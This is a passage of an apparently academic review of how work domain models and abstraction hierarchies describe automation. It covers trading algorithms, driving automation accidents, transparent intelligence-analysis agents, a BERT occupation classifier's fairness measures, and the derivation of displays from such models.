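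Suppose also that the share has fallen from $23.10 over the last 14 days, with an average gain of 5 cents and an average loss of 20 cents. G/L is 0.25 and the index is 20. Both conditions hold, so the algorithm buys. In effect, it buys shares that have risen over several months and then dropped in the last few weeks. The two conditions will rarely hold on the same day because a sharp fall tends to pull the 50-day average down.

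The algorithm then places ten orders, each for a random quantity between 400 and 800 shares, so the total is between 4,000 and 8,000 shares. If every quantity is equally likely, the total will average 6,000 shares, worth $126,000 at $21 per share, but the trader needs $168,000 available to cover the largest possible purchase.

She can also use these figures to check the algorithm. The random quantities tend to even out, so about 99% of totals should be between 5,000 and 7,000. A total of 7,800 would break no limit but would be a good reason to look for a programming error. Li and Burns list a wrong order quantity among the faults a trader may face.

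During normal operation, she can watch every trade but doesn't have to. She can cancel or change an order, sell the position or stop the whole system, but she cannot change the buying criterion while the algorithm is running.

### When the market dries up

A liquid market has enough buyers and sellers for people to trade without moving the price much. When liquidity falls, a trader may pay more than she intended, and the difference is called slippage. Suppose the algorithm buys 6,000 shares for an expected gain of ten cents each, or $600. Slippage of two cents a share would cost $120 and leave a profit of $480. Slippage of 35 cents a share would cost $2,100, and the trade would lose $1,500.

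The two buying conditions depend only on past prices, not on the number of shares on offer, so the algorithm would keep buying unless the designers added another check. A trader could learn this from a description of the rule, but not from the algorithm's recent profits.

Li and Burns drew separate ladders for routine operation and for unanticipated situations. For basket trading, the unanticipated situation was that some orders did not go through. Suppose a trader wants to put 50% of her money in one product, 30% in another and 20% in a third. If the order for the third fails, she holds only the first two, in proportions of 62.5% and 37.5%, and loses some of the protection she wanted from spreading her money. For trend following, they considered disturbances including programming errors, political events and a loss of liquidity.

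| Step | Basket, routine | Basket, orders fail | Trend following, routine | Trend following, liquidity fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Trader | Software | Software | Software |
| Observation | Software | Trader | Trader, optional | Trader |
| Identification | Software | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Interpretation and evaluation | Trader | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Task definition | Trader | Trader | Software | Trader |
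| Planning | Trader | Software | Software | Software |
| Execution | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The basket trader has to take back observation and identification. She was deciding on the trades, so she knows what she was trying to achieve. The trend-following trader has to take back identification, interpretation, evaluation and task definition all at once, and must now watch the market, which was optional before.

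She first has to look at several shares and market indexes to tell whether one share has few sellers or the whole market is failing, as in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. She also needs to know the algorithm's rule to work out how it will respond. Then she has to find out which of its orders the exchange has already processed. If six of the ten have gone through, she owns about 3,600 shares. Stopping the algorithm prevents further purchases, but she still has to decide whether to sell those shares in a market with few buyers.

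According to Li and Burns, this part of the work can take a very long time, while the algorithm trades in milliseconds. The trader also has fewer ways to recover than in basket trading. She can change the algorithm's settings, or accept the loss and sell. Designers can prepare only for extreme conditions they foresee, by building in a precautionary trade, which appears on the ladder as a leap from the state of the system to a goal.

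The ladder for the liquidity failure also shows a weakness that Li and Burns do not discuss. After the trader chooses what to do, the same algorithm works out the details of the recovery order. This is sensible if the market caused the problem, but if an error in the algorithm's order quantities caused it, she would be relying on the faulty part to repair the damage and should enter the order another way.

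Work can also move gradually between the trader and the algorithm, in either direction. A trader might take over interpreting the market because conditions look abnormal, or collect data herself because she thinks the automatic feed is too slow. She might hand over more steps when better computers or prediction models become available. An analyst could record each change by shading a new copy of the ladder. Li and Burns hoped this would help model adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during operation, but they left that for later research.

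### Layering or separate models?

Li and Burns recommend layering when the degree of automation varies, or when designers are still deciding what to automate. A designer can shade several versions of one base model and compare what each would leave to the trader before programming any of them. Li and Burns did not set out to show that layering is better than the dual-model approach, and they recommend separate models for existing systems with a fixed degree of automation, such as the camera in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis*, and for operators who have to diagnose or repair the automation.

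That flexibility partly addresses Naikar and Elix's objection to fixing the division of work in advance, but each shaded copy still represents only one division.

A layered hierarchy also shows very little about how the algorithm works. Li and Burns had to remove the moving averages to make one base model fit both scenarios, so the shaded hierarchy shows that an algorithm is buying and selling but not what makes it buy. The rule it follows is in their notes on the ladder. A separate hierarchy for the algorithm could include the two averages, the index and the reason for choosing 30 as the limit. A trader who suspects that the limit no longer suits the market would find this separate hierarchy more useful than the shaded one.

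For the water tank too, an operator would need the controller's own hierarchy to trace the faulty thermometer. An analyst could provide both that hierarchy and the shading, but would then have to keep two kinds of diagram up to date.

The layer also doesn't show shared work. Li and Burns say that it could include shared functions, but for simplicity they assigned every entry to either the trader or the automation. This suits traded control, in which a person and a machine take turns, but not shared control, in which both act at the same time, as when a driver and a car's steering system turn the wheel together. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treats the choice between the two as a major question in automation design. With only two shades, an analyst would have to represent the jointly steered car as if either the driver or the steering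 system were steering alone.

### Layering automation onto a model of driving

Zhang and Lintern (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, applied layering to cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation in all conditions). Zhang and Lintern modelled a manual car at level 0, then added the automation for levels 2 and 4. They saw this as imitating how the industry works, because they thought manufacturers had automated whichever driving functions they could without first working out which benefits the automation should bring.

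The base model covers one private car in city traffic. Its top level is mobility, and its second level contains the values of safety, productivity and efficiency. Zhang and Lintern took these values from a review of more than 40 surveys, which found that they were the main benefits people expected from automated vehicles. Productivity means being able to do something else while travelling, such as making a phone call, and efficiency means shorter journeys. The third level contains three kinds of driving function, the fourth contains technical functions, such as detecting obstructions, and the fifth contains physical resources, such as the driver, the controls and the road.

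An analyst can read the links as a chain. A map shows route information, which helps the driver plan a route. Planning the route makes the journey more efficient, which contributes to mobility. Route information also has a less obvious link to controlling the car, because a driver who knows her exit is coming can change lanes in time.

| SAE level | Speed and lane keeping | Manoeuvres in traffic | Planning the journey |
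|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Automation, with the driver supervising | Driver | Driver |
| 4 | Automation | Automation | Automation navigates; driver chooses the destination |

Zhang and Lintern used an extra shade for entries that either the driver or the automation can manage, which fills part of the gap in the trading models. The level 4 automation works only in specified conditions, but within them the driver may sleep. Zhang and Lintern did not draw a model for level 3, at which the car drives itself but the driver must take over when asked. That is a pity, because a layered model should help to explain sudden handovers.

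### Doubtful links

Zhang and Lintern put question marks on links where they doubted that a function supported a value. The table summarises the judgements they made before considering any accidents.

| SAE level | Safety | Productivity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubtful | No support | Doubtful |
| 2 | Doubtful | No support | No more than at level 0 |
| 4 | Apparently adequate | Supported | Apparently adequate |

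The question marks at level 0 reflect an assumption in the surveys that manual driving needs improvement. Those at level 2 are there because the automation can prevent speeding and unintended lane changes but may also encourage drivers to look away. A reader who saw only the diagrams could wrongly conclude that there is equal evidence against the two kinds of car.

Productivity has no support at level 2 because a driver who has to supervise the car cannot safely do other demanding work. At level 4, she can give her whole attention to something else. Zhang and Lintern argue that the term "multitasking" is misleading in both cases, because people at level 2 switch between driving and another task, and each switch takes mental effort, while people at level 4 have no driving task to switch back to.

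The level 2 model is most useful for finding connections between the car's work and the driver's. Snow can hide the lane markings from both the sensors and the driver, so that lane keeping stops working, and the same weather may have made the road icy. During manual driving, she would have felt the car's handling change through the steering wheel and pedals. After a period of automated driving, she may have to take control without having felt that change.

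The driver may also not know which functions she has taken back. Zhang and Lintern recount an incident that the researcher Mica Endsley had while driving a Tesla. She took over the steering and thought she had also switched off the cruise control. It was still on, so she entered a curve uncomfortably fast and had to brake. On a Tesla, moving the steering wheel disengages lane keeping, whereas Cadillac's system resumes after the driver has steered for a moment. An analyst therefore needs to shade speed and steering separately and make a different version of the model for each manufacturer. Drivers who change cars also need to know the difference.

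### Six accidents

Zhang and Lintern then mapped six accidents onto the models, using reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board. Four involved Teslas with Autopilot, a level 2 system, switched on.

| Place and date | What the car hit |
|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | A lorry's semitrailer |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | A stationary fire engine |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | A crash barrier cushion |
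| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | A lorry's semitrailer |

In the Williston and Delray Beach accidents, a lorry was crossing the Tesla's path. Both cars were travelling at the speed their drivers had set, and neither the automation nor the driver tried to avoid the collision. In the two Californian accidents, as Zhang and Lintern describe them, each Tesla had slowed down behind another vehicle, then sped up towards the obstacle when that vehicle left the lane.

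In the model, either the sensors or the driver can detect an obstacle, but both failed to do so in all four accidents. The instructions required the driver to pay attention, but the car checked this mainly through contact with the steering wheel. Some drivers apparently moved the wheel often enough to prevent an alarm while doing something else. Zhang and Lintern trace the failures to several parts of the model, including the sensors, instructions, alarm and displays, as well as to driver inattention.

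They also question how the cars combined camera and radar, since the software registered an obstacle only when both agreed. Suppose each sensor detects an unusual shape 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time, independently of the other. If the software required both signals, it would detect the shape 81% of the time and raise a false alarm 0.01% of the time. If it accepted either signal, it would detect the shape 99% of the time but raise a false alarm about 2% of the time, and a car that often brakes for no reason is dangerous too. The hierarchy can show that detection depends on both sensors, but an engineer needs measurements like these to choose between the two rules.

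The other two accidents involved level 4 test vehicles. In Las Vegas in November 2017, a self-driving shuttle stopped safely behind a lorry, which then reversed slowly into it. This suggested that the automation could not respond to another driver's unexpected manoeuvre. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a test car struck a pedestrian who was crossing its lane. Because of these accidents, Zhang and Lintern put question marks on the level 4 links to safety that had previously seemed adequate.

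This mapping leaves out the attendant in each test vehicle, who was supposed to intervene but failed to prevent the accident. Zhang and Lintern deliberately analysed only the automation. Their level 4 model has no links from the driver to detecting hazards or controlling the car, so it cannot represent the attendant's work. In terms of supervision, the test vehicles were closer to level 2, because a person was responsible for noticing what the automation missed.

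Six accidents also can't show whether automation makes driving safer. That would require comparing accidents per kilometre for automated and manual cars in similar conditions. Zhang and Lintern accept that they cannot generalise from so few cases, but tentatively suggest that automation reduces some types of accident and increases others.

### Level 4 cars in public use

Level 4 vehicles are now available for use in city traffic, though Zhang and Lintern described them as still under test and unavailable. In September 2026, Waymo began opening its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It had introduced a paid monthly membership for frequent riders in June (Waymo, 2026).

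The level 4 model is more relevant now that these taxis have arrived, but it does not fit them exactly. Zhang and Lintern excluded commercial passenger transport and modelled a private car whose occupant may take control. A taxi passenger chooses a destination but is not responsible for the driving. The company that runs the service has to decide where and in what weather its cars may operate, and what to do when one gets stuck. An analyst helping the company's supervisors would need to treat the whole fleet as the system being analysed. The accidents of 2017 and 2018 are also poor evidence about the safety of cars that carry passengers in 2026.

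### How the researchers checked their models

Li and Burns did not test their models on traders, for example by asking them to use the shaded diagrams during a simulated market failure, and Zhang and Lintern did not test theirs on drivers. Staff traders and other experts helped Li and Burns describe the scenarios and assign the functions, which gives the trading models some support. Zhang and Lintern relied on manuals, engineering documents and their own experience as drivers.

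Zhang and Lintern also intended the accident mapping to validate the driving models. It shows that a reader can use the models to discuss real accidents, but Zhang and Lintern knew how the accidents had happened and did not say in advance what result would count against the models. In a stronger test, researchers would give drivers the level 2 model without the accident reports, describe the moment when the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, and ask what the car will do and what the drivers must do themselves. The researchers could then compare these answers with those of drivers who had read only the manual.

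In *Exploring Automated Trading*, Li later built trading displays from the layered models and tested them in a simulation. Those experiments give evidence about whether the models can lead to a useful display, not about whether each function is shaded correctly.

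## How can a machine-learning model be described from its purpose down to its data?

The designers of the trend-following algorithm can write down its rule, so a trader can read it alongside the shaded diagram. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody writes the resulting rule. Its developers can still describe what the model is for, which criteria it has to meet, which functions it serves and which data it depends on. Researchers have tried this with software for criminal intelligence and with a model that predicts people's occupations. Abstract function is the hardest level to fill, because a text classifier has no obvious equivalent to the conservation of energy in a water tank.

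### Opaque algorithms in police intelligence

In *Algorithmic opacity*, Paudyal and Wong (2018) proposed the abstraction hierarchy as a remedy for algorithms whose workings police analysts cannot inspect. These analysts increasingly rely on machine-learning programs to find patterns and unusual events in large data sets. An analyst who can't see how a program produced a result can't judge for herself whether it is sound. Paudyal and Wong consider this a source of several ethical problems.

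Paudyal and Wong worked on VALCRI, an EU-funded project on software for criminal intelligence analysis. VALCRI's *Project Periodic Report* (2018) covers May 2014 to June 2018. For the project, they developed an abstraction hierarchy and an abstraction-decomposition space, and used both to identify functional relationships and invariants that matter for ethical goals. An invariant is a relation that should hold in every case, like the mass balance in the water tank.

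Suppose an analyst is describing a program that groups burglaries that the same person may have committed. Its functional purpose is to help solve burglaries within the law. One criterion at the next level is that the program should not link crimes more readily in areas that the police patrol more. Below that is the function of comparing crimes, then the capacities of the comparison method, and then the records of time, place and method of entry.

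If the program groups nine burglaries and seven come from one housing estate, the analyst can follow the hierarchy's links from the fairness criterion down to the recorded locations. She can then ask whether the program would still group these burglaries without the locations. She would have no particular reason to ask this if she saw only a list of similarity scores. The hierarchy doesn't show the answer, so somebody has to run the program again without the locations to find out.

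### When "No link found" is not enough

Hepenstal, Kodagoda, Paudyal, Wong and colleagues (2019) set out a framework for transparency in defence intelligence in *Algorithmic transparency of conversational agents*. They define transparency as how easily a user can explain a system's results and inspect and verify its goals and constraints in context. The context includes the situation and the user's idea of how the system works.

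The group applied this definition to a conversational agent, a program that answers questions in ordinary language. *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an analyst who asks whether Person A and Person B are linked. The agent replies, "No link found." This answer may be correct and still mislead her, because she does not know what the agent counts as a link.

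Suppose A has phoned C, and C shares an address with B. An agent that accepts only direct links will find no connection between A and B, but one that follows chains of records will connect them in two steps. The analyst may have meant either kind of connection. If she meant to include chains and the agent checks only direct links, she may drop a useful line of inquiry.

Following every chain would cause the opposite problem, because almost any suspect might then have a "link" to A. If each person in the database has links to 20 others, up to 380 people are two steps away from A, and up to 7,220 are three steps away.

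The example shows why the definition has two parts. When a search finds no records, methods that explain a result by displaying the records behind it have nothing to display, and the analyst instead needs to know the limits of the search.

### How Pan makes its search visible

Hepenstal and colleagues built a prototype agent called Pan to show such limits. They first interviewed four intelligence analysts about memorable investigations. One described a kidnapping in which a witness had seen a vulnerable man forced into a car. From the interviews, the researchers derived more than 600 questions that an investigator might ask an agent, such as who lives at an address or whether the victim has been attacked before.

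The researchers then worked out which operations a program must perform to answer each question, and organised them under the cues, goals, expectations and actions in Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making. The table shows their scheme for the question about A and B.

| Aspect | What the agent does | What the analyst can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Takes the two names from the question | Has it identified the right people? |
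| Expectation | Assumes that the database contains both people and a pattern connecting them | Is either person missing from the data? |
| Action | Searches for the single shortest path between them | Would a longer or different path matter? |
| Goal | Confirms whether there is a link | Did she want a list of links instead? |
| Reason | Keeps what it finds for further exploration | Does this help with her next question? |

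In Pan, each operation corresponds to a code module with a description the user can read. An analyst who sees that the agent looks only for the shortest path knows it may leave out other connections. For example, it might report that two men were involved in the same assault and omit a longer chain of payments between them.

Pan also has to choose the right modules for a new question. For this, the researchers used formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for grouping objects by shared attributes, to group questions by the operations needed to answer them. "How many vehicles are in the network?" and "Has the victim been reported in any activity?" both require a search for adjacent information, so they belong to the same broad group. They are separated at a lower level because one asks for a count and the other for a confirmation. The method produced ten complete groups, which the researchers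 call intentions.

A text classifier matches each new question to one of the ten intentions. It was over 99% accurate, but the test used only about 132 questions, a fifth of the 658 labelled ones. The researchers had prepared them in the same way as the training questions, so investigators who phrase things differently may get worse results. Pan's description is exact for the modules, because engineers wrote them, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose one intention over another.

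The analysts the group consulted cared much more about the search than about the classifier. In *What are you thinking?*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed four other experienced analysts prepared answers about a fictional investigation. One version of the answers gave the data behind them, and the other also gave the search method and its limits. All four analysts wanted to be able to clarify, verify and justify what the system had done, partly because analysts may have to defend their conclusions in court.

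The answers also included a "concept match confidence" of 0.92, which measured how well the question fitted an intention. Analysts found this confusing, and one had thought it referred to the data. An investigator who made that mistake could treat a high score for understanding the question as strong evidence against a suspect. The four interviews show that an accurate number can do harm if its user doesn't know what it measures, though they can't show how common the mistake would be.

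### What Pan owes to cognitive work analysis

Most of Pan's design comes from other methods, as the table shows.

| Part of the design | Main source |
|---|---|
| Showing goals and constraints | The 2019 transparency framework, which shares this aim with work domain analysis |
| The investigators' questions | Cognitive task analysis |
| Cues, goals, expectations and actions | Recognition-primed decision model |
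| The ten intentions | Formal concept analysis |
| Matching a new question to an intention | Text classification |

Pan's diagram of intentions somewhat resembles an abstraction hierarchy, since both place general entries above specific ones. But the lines in Pan's diagram show that questions share operations, while the lines in an abstraction hierarchy connect ends with means. Pan's diagram has operations that every question requires at the top, such as passing on the details in the question, where an abstraction hierarchy for the same work would have purposes, such as finding a kidnapped man alive.

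The "reason" in Pan's scheme resembles an upward link, but it belongs to a single question. An abstraction hierarchy would also contain purposes and criteria that don't appear in any question, such as protecting the privacy of the victim's neighbours.

Pan can acquire new intentions as people use it, which is a problem for both kinds of diagram. The same question might trigger a different search next month. An analyst who has to reproduce her search in court would need to know which version of Pan she used.

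### A model that predicts occupations

In *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms*, Obolonkova (2025) built a machine-learning model and described it with an abstraction hierarchy. Wong supervised this master's thesis at Auckland University of Technology.

The model is a version of BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to a task by training it further on labelled examples. Obolonkova adapted it to predict which of 28 occupations a person has from a short biography. The biographies came from a public collection that records each person's occupation and gender, with gender recorded only as male or female. Obolonkova used 10,000 for training and another 10,000 for testing, and kept the gender imbalance of the original data.

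The model predicted the right occupation for 81% of the test biographies, with almost the same accuracy for women (82%) and men (81%). Accuracy varied much more between occupations. The model recognised 87% of the professors, who made up 29% of the test set, but none of the 45 paralegals.

Obolonkova then used SHAP to score how much each word contributed to a prediction. For a biography of an economist who had been an assistant professor at the University of Chicago, the model predicted "professor". The word "Professor" contributed 0.132, the two strongest mentions of "economics" contributed 0.055 and 0.051, and "Research" contributed 0.046. A full stop, a comma and the word "of" together contributed 0.055, as much as the strongest mention of "economics".

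A recruiter could reasonably accept "Professor" as evidence of a person's occupation, but she could not connect the comma to anything in her work. She might wonder whether the model would have made the same prediction if the text had been punctuated differently.

### Measuring the contrast in an explanation

To summarise such scores in one number, Obolonkova devised a measure called explanation contrastivity. It uses P, the sum of the positive scores for the predicted occupation, and N, the sum of the negative scores without their minus signs:

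contrastivity = larger of P and N / (1 + smaller of P and N)

The thesis lists ten positive scores for the economist, which add up to 0.402, and one negative score of 0.003. From these alone:

contrastivity = 0.402 / (1 + 0.003) ≈ 0.40

The thesis gives two conflicting interpretations of this number. In the first, 1 indicates a perfect balance between positive and negative evidence, and values near 0 indicate extreme imbalance. This doesn't match the formula, which gives 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, when P and N are both 0.4, and 0.9 when P is 0.9 and N is 0. Elsewhere, Obolonkova interprets values between 0.8 and 1 as a sign that an explanation clearly supports the predicted occupation, which fits the formula better.

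Even on that reading, the measure may add little to the model's output. SHAP scores sum to the difference between this output and the average one, so P − N equals this difference. When N is close to zero, contrastivity is almost the same number. If the output is a probability, the measure then mostly shows how much more probable "professor" was for this man's biography than for an average one.

Opposing evidence can also raise the score. If P is 0.8 and N is 0.4, the difference is still 0.4, but contrastivity is 0.8/1.4, or about 0.57. A recruiter would probably expect the case with more evidence against it to score lower.

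The idea behind contrastivity comes from research on how people explain things. In his review of that research, Tim Miller stresses that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. A recruiter might ask why the model chose "professor" and not "accountant". To find out, she would need to see which words favoured one occupation over the other, but contrastivity compares the evidence for and against "professor".

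### Comparing women and men

Obolonkova tested whether average contrastivity differed between women and men in each occupation, and compared the results with differences in accuracy. The accuracy measure, F1, combines precision and recall. For surgeons, precision is the share of predicted surgeons who really are surgeons, and recall is the share of real surgeons whom the model recognises:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

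The first eight rows of the table show the occupations that Obolonkova lists as having a difference in accuracy. The last two show the other occupations with a significant difference in contrastivity. The p-value is the probability of a difference in contrastivity at least this large if the true averages were equal.

| Occupation | Women | Men | F1, women | F1, men | p-value for contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
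| Accountant | 44 | 88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.115 |
| Dietitian | 97 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.130 |
| DJ | 5 | 30 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.396 |
| Fashion model | 166 | 36 | 0.83 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Pastor | 19 | 57 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.043 |
| Rapper | 6 | 31 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.004 |
| Surgeon | 47 | 311 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.085 |
| Teacher | 261 | 164 | 0.69 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |
| Nurse | 418 | 41 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.044 |
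| Physician | 531 | 532 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.001 |

Obolonkova reports that the measure identified 66.7% of the cases with a bias in accuracy, but in the table it identified only four of the eight occupations at the usual 5% threshold (fashion models, pastors, rappers and teachers). Obolonkova attributes the misses to small group sizes, which is plausible for DJs and dietitians. The accuracy figures for those groups are just as uncertain, since one more correct prediction among the five female DJs would raise recall by 20 percentage points.

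Some of the six significant results may be due to chance. With 28 tests at the 5% threshold, one or two would be significant on average even if women and men did not differ. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0018. Only the results for fashion models, physicians and teachers meet it.

Obolonkova considers the result for physicians a probable false alarm because accuracy differed by only 3%. But the thesis's tables show an eight-point difference in F1, so the measure may have detected a real problem.

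For surgeons, comparing miss rates is simpler and more informative than measuring contrastivity. The model recognised 55% of the female surgeons and 75% of the male ones, so it missed about 21 of 47 women and 78 of 311 men. A standard test of those two miss rates gives a p-value below 0.01, while the test of contrastivity gives 0.085. A female surgeon was nearly twice as likely as a male one to go unrecognised, which a recruiter can understand without learning a new measure.

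### What the thesis's hierarchy describes

Obolonkova's hierarchy connects data and explanations to the aims of fairness and explainability. The table simplifies it and uses the older names for the levels.

| Level | Fairness branch | Explainability branch |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Transparency of the AI system | Transparency of the AI system |
| Abstract function | Fairness | Explainability |
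| Generalised function | Detecting and classifying imbalances | Reasoning about a prediction |
| Physical function | Comparing group sizes and accuracy | Calculating contrastivity and the importance of words |
| Physical form | Biographies, occupation labels and gender counts | Words and their SHAP scores |

The placement of some entries is uncertain. The checks on group size and accuracy appear as central, higher-level functions in one chapter and as lower-level functions in another. Critics of the abstraction hierarchy complain about this kind of inconsistency.

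Obolonkova accurately describes the hierarchy as a model of AI development and operation. It covers the work of checking a model's data, predictions and explanations, but not how BERT's internal layers turn text into a prediction. It also doesn't show whether BERT relies on the words that SHAP scores highly.

The hierarchy also leaves out hiring, although its intended user is a human resources specialist. Its top entry is transparency, but a company classifies biographies to find people for jobs. Transparency helps its staff notice when the classifier does this badly or unfairly. A specialist who follows the links upwards, asking "why?" at each step, will therefore reach an answer about the quality of the AI system, not about recruitment.

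This matters less to a developer, whose job is to build and check the model, because the hierarchy shows reasonably well what to check. The hierarchy resembles the separate one for a camera's automatic exposure, except that nobody has drawn a matching hierarchy for the work the model supports.

### A dashboard for fairness

Obolonkova designed a dashboard from the hierarchy, adapting Risk Mapper, a display that researchers had used for financial risk. Each occupation is a point on a chart. Its horizontal position shows the ratio of men to women, and its vertical position shows the difference in F1. Dashed lines mark the limits an organisation considers acceptable, and a bold border marks a significant difference in contrastivity.

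Professors appear near the centre, with 1.3 men for each woman and no difference in F1. Surgeons appear far out on both axes, with 6.6 men for each woman and a 22-point difference in F1. A specialist can see at once that surgeons need attention, and can open a second screen to examine individual biographies.

Another rule flags occupations where contrastivity does not differ significantly but F1 differs by at least seven points. The rule also includes a condition on the ratio of men to women, but as written, every possible ratio meets it.

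The second screen highlights the important words in a biography and rates its contrastivity on a scale from red to green, where green means sufficient reasoning. Since contrastivity largely follows the model's output, a confident mistake could appear in green, and a specialist who checked only the red cases would miss it.

The dashboard's most serious gap concerns the purpose at the top of the hierarchy. The model recognised no paralegals, male or female, so the difference in F1 between men and women is zero and the occupation looks perfectly fair on the vertical axis. The chart would draw attention to the small number of male paralegals, but not to the fact that a company using this model would find no paralegals.

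### What can replace the laws of physics?

A hierarchy for the recruiter has to begin with her work. Suppose a recruitment site uses the occupation classifier to choose which biographies to show her when she looks for a surgeon. The functional purposes are to find suitable people for jobs and comply with discrimination law. The abstract function level must then contain principles or criteria that connect these purposes to the classifier.

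Unlike the water tank's energy balance, each possible counterpart in a learned model either depends on someone's choice or is hard for the recruiter to check.

**Error costs.** The site can make two kinds of mistake: it can hide a surgeon from the recruiter, or show her somebody who is not a surgeon. Suppose the first mistake costs ten times as much as the second, because she loses a possible hire and not just a minute of reading. If p is the probability that a person is a surgeon, the site should show the biography when:

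p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1

This is true when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. A classifier that picks the most probable occupation doesn't use this threshold. If it gives a biography a 60% chance of belonging to a physician and a 30% chance of belonging to a surgeon, it will label the person a physician. The recruiter will then never see the candidate, although a 30% chance is well above the 9% that justifies a minute of the recruiter's time.

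Error costs belong at the abstract function level because they show whether the classifier is serving its purpose, and they affect several functions, including predicting occupations and choosing which cases a person should review. But they depend on who is judging. The surgeon who loses a job offer might consider being overlooked much more serious than the recruiter does. Analysts should record in the model whose judgement the costs reflect.

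A model is **calibrated** if events it gives a certain probability happen about that often. If it gives each of 200 biographies a 30% probability of "surgeon", about 60 should belong to surgeons. If only 12 do, the true rate is 6%, and under the rule above the site should not show them. The site can therefore weigh the harms of different errors sensibly only if the model is calibrated.

Calibration is also the candidate most like a check on an instrument, because anyone with enough labelled examples can test it. A model can be accurate without being calibrated, and the thesis gives no calibration figures. The tank's operator can test the energy balance from the screen, but the recruiter can't test calibration that way because she doesn't know people's true occupations in advance. The site would need to check a sample regularly, separately for women and men. The test set has only 47 female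 surgeons, so dividing them into ten probability bands would leave fewer than five per band on average.

A fairness limit needs to specify which definition of fairness it uses, because different definitions require different things. Statistical parity, one of the thesis's fairness measures, requires the model to give a label to the same share of each group. In the test set, 9.1% of the women and 0.8% of the men were nurses, so a classifier that made no mistakes would violate statistical parity.

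Equal recall suits this purpose better, since it requires the model to recognise the same share of real nurses in each group. The classifier performed badly by that criterion because it missed 13% of the female nurses and 37% of the male ones.

Even sensible limits can conflict. If q is the share of nurses in a group, the share of its other members whom the model wrongly labels as nurses is:

false alarm rate = q / (1 − q) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

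Suppose precision and recall are both 80% for women and for men. The false alarm rate is then about 2.0% for women and 0.15% for men, so women who are not nurses are wrongly labeled as nurses about 13 times as often as men who are not nurses. The designers cannot remove this difference while keeping precision and recall at 80% for both groups, because a larger share of the women are nurses. Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in 2016 in research on predicting reoffending.

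This relation is the nearest equivalent to the mass balance. It follows from arithmetic and holds regardless of what the designers intend. It does not determine which kind of equality they should prefer, so this level of the description must include both the relation and the organisation's choice.

**Information flow.** Li and Burns included the flow of market information in their model of trading, and a classifier also depends on what reaches it. Information theory supplies a strict limit:

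I(occupation; prediction) ≤ I(occupation; text)

Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Once the model is trained, processing a text cannot add information about the person's occupation that the text does not contain. If the site cuts off long biographies before the sentence that mentions surgery, no improvement to the later processing will recover that information.

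The limit is as firm as a physical law, but a recruiter would find it hard to use, because estimating I for real biographies is difficult and gives a result in bits. It also can't show which information the model should use. Deleting "he" and "she" may leave other clues to gender, such as a first name. For her, it is probably better to list the missing and forbidden information as limits on particular functions, and keep the general principle for engineers.

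A hierarchy for the recruiter might therefore look like this:

| Level | Occupation classifier on a recruitment site |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Finding suitable people for jobs; complying with discrimination law |
| Abstract function | Cost of missed candidates against time spent on review; calibration; limits on differences in recall between women and men |
| Generalised function | Predicting occupations, selecting biographies, reviewing doubtful cases, correcting labels |
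| Physical function | What the classifier can recognise, such as surgeons but not paralegals; how many biographies a recruiter can review |
| Physical form | The trained model, the 10,000 training biographies, the biographies on the site |

The criteria in the second row would apply equally to a human reader who sorted the biographies, because they do not describe how BERT works. A recruiter looking for a paralegal can follow the links from the classifier's inability to recognise paralegals, through the function of selecting biographies, to the consequences of missing every candidate. She would then know to search for the word "paralegal" herself. After retraining the model, the developers would have to repeat the test before she could stop doing so.

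## Do displays built from these models help people supervise algorithms?

The work domain model is more likely to help a recruiter if it shapes the screen she already uses, because she is unlikely to consult a five-row table every time she searches for a surgeon. In several experiments, displays based on such models, or on similar descriptions of goals and limits, helped people notice wrong advice or diagnose faults. Most of these experiments were small, and it is less certain that the participants also made better decisions.

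### From a model to a display

Ecological interface design is the usual method of turning a work domain model into a display. The designer goes through the levels of the abstraction hierarchy and lists what a user must see in order to check each constraint. She then chooses a visual form for each of these information requirements. For the tank that supplies water at 40 °C, she might produce this list:

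| Level | What the operator needs to see | A way to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Required and actual temperature and supply | Target zones on the scales |
| Abstract function | Mass and energy entering, leaving and stored | Bars for inflow and outflow, joined by a line |
| Generalised function | Rates of supply, heating and removal | A diagram of the flows |
| Physical function | Settings and capacities of the valve and heater | Sliders with their limits marked |
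| Physical form | Position of the equipment | A plan of the plant |

The bars for the mass balance could share a scale, with inflow along the top of the tank, outflow along the bottom, and a line joining their ends. When the two flows are equal, the line is vertical. When 5 kg/s enters and 4 kg/s leaves, the line leans and the operator expects the level to rise. If the level stays the same, she can see without doing any arithmetic that water is missing.

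Vicente and Rasmussen proposed three principles for the visual form, one for each of Rasmussen's categories of behaviour. For skill-based behaviour, people should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging the heater's slider. For rule-based behaviour, each constraint should have its own consistent visual cue, so that responding to the cue means responding to the constraint. For knowledge-based behaviour, the display should represent the abstraction hierarchy, so that people can reason with it during an unfamiliar event without remembering it.

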